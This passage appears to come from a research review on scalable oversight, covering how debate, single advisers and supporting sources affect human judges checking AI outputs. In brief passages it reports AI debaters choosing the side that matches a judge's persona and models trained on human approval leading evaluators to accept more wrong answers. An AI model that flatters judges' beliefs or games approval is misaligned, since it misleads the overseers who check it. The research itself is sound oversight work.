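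Averaged over all the advisers, 46% of judges who started out wrong ended up right after hearing an adviser, almost exactly the same share as after a debate. But 31% of judges who started out right gave up their answer, compared with 15% after a debate. Debate therefore did better mainly because fewer judges gave up correct answers.

Judges also kept their first answer more often after a debate (74% of sessions) than with an adviser (63%), and they were still more accurate. Help that changes people's minds more often isn't necessarily better, because they may give up a true belief for someone else's false one.

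After debate, judges did 40 points better on claims they had initially got right than on those they had got wrong. This suggests that their beliefs still influenced them, although the claims they got wrong at first were probably harder too. Debate corrected 62% of wrong answers when judges had little confidence in them and 33% when they had strong confidence. This fits the prediction that independent evidence weakens belief-matching, and that people rely more on a belief when they are surer of it. But Rahman and colleagues had no group that answered twice without help, so some judges may have corrected themselves just by thinking again.

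Carro and colleagues used more obscure subjects, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Participants who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those with a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

About half of the gain from debate could have come from guessing again, because participants started below the 50% accuracy that guessing would produce. Judging by the reported percentages, roughly 90 people read a debate and 80 had an adviser, and with groups of that size the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore adds only a little support to the results on COVID-19 claims.

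Judges' confidence after a debate was a fairly useful sign of accuracy. Across the debate sessions and the sessions where participants later discussed the question in groups, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. The discussion itself did not improve accuracy. Votes taken after the debate were right in 62.5% of groups, compared with 43% before it.

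Language models responded differently from the human judges. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about a topic, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. Debate seems to have strengthened whichever belief Claude started with. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief. A model told to hold a belief may not behave like a person who has formed one, so these results are weak evidence about human raters.

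### Errors that evidence alone does not reveal

People may miss an error even when they have all the evidence they need to find it. In Beck, Eckman and colleagues' *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people decided whether an AI system had correctly extracted figures, as it had supposedly done, from tables of greenhouse-gas emissions in company reports. Each table was on the same screen as the rules for choosing the figure.

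Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the rules. In another case, only 21% of participants recognised that a figure was correct, which required understanding two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. The same evidence can therefore make one error easy to find and another hard to find, depending on what the reader understands. Expertise would probably make checking more reliable here, so the effects of expertise and verifiability are hard to separate completely, even in an experiment.

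Beck and colleagues also found that participants who disliked AI and automation were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. Like the radiologists' distrust of AI, this dislike should matter less when both answers come from a language model. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

People rejected fewer figures when they were asked to supply the right figure for each one they rejected. Extra effort can therefore discourage people from correcting an answer, much as a confident tone discouraged them from buying feedback in Sah and colleagues' experiment. Participants checking the AI's figures spent about 55 seconds on each table whether the figure was right or wrong, and participants in Si and colleagues' experiment also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

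### Help that becomes something to agree with

Raters who are given help may defer to it just as they would otherwise defer to their own beliefs. The results with a single adviser support this objection. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges' final answers matched the adviser's position in 73% of sessions and their own first answer in 63%. An adviser who argued for the truth instead of the falsehood raised final accuracy by about 40 points among judges who started out right and 56 points among those who started out wrong. Advisers reduced belief-matching but did not make judges more accurate, because half of the advisers argued for the wrong answer.

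The objection applies more to verdicts than to sources. A source can also be wrong or incomplete, but the passages in Si and colleagues' experiment helped people distinguish true claims from false ones without giving a verdict. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers using the full document, selected passages or supporting information from a language model. Those who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers, and the group with the language model's support scored higher on both. The researchers made 70% of the answers correct, so accepting most of them was reasonable, but accepting more answers makes it easier to miss the wrong ones.

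Opposing arguments offer some protection, as long as the language models supplying them don't adapt to the person judging. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models choosing a side tended to defend the position that matched the judge's stated persona rather than the models' own prior beliefs. An adviser that behaved this way would give a rater with a false belief more reasons to keep it. Assigning each debater a side, as Rahman and colleagues did, prevents both from arguing for what the judge already believes.

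Training a model can also change how useful a check is. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that after models were trained on human approval, time-limited evaluators accepted more wrong answers, while correctness barely rose. Carro and colleagues prompted their debaters but did not train them on the judges' decisions, so their results may not hold for debaters trained on many rounds of human approval.
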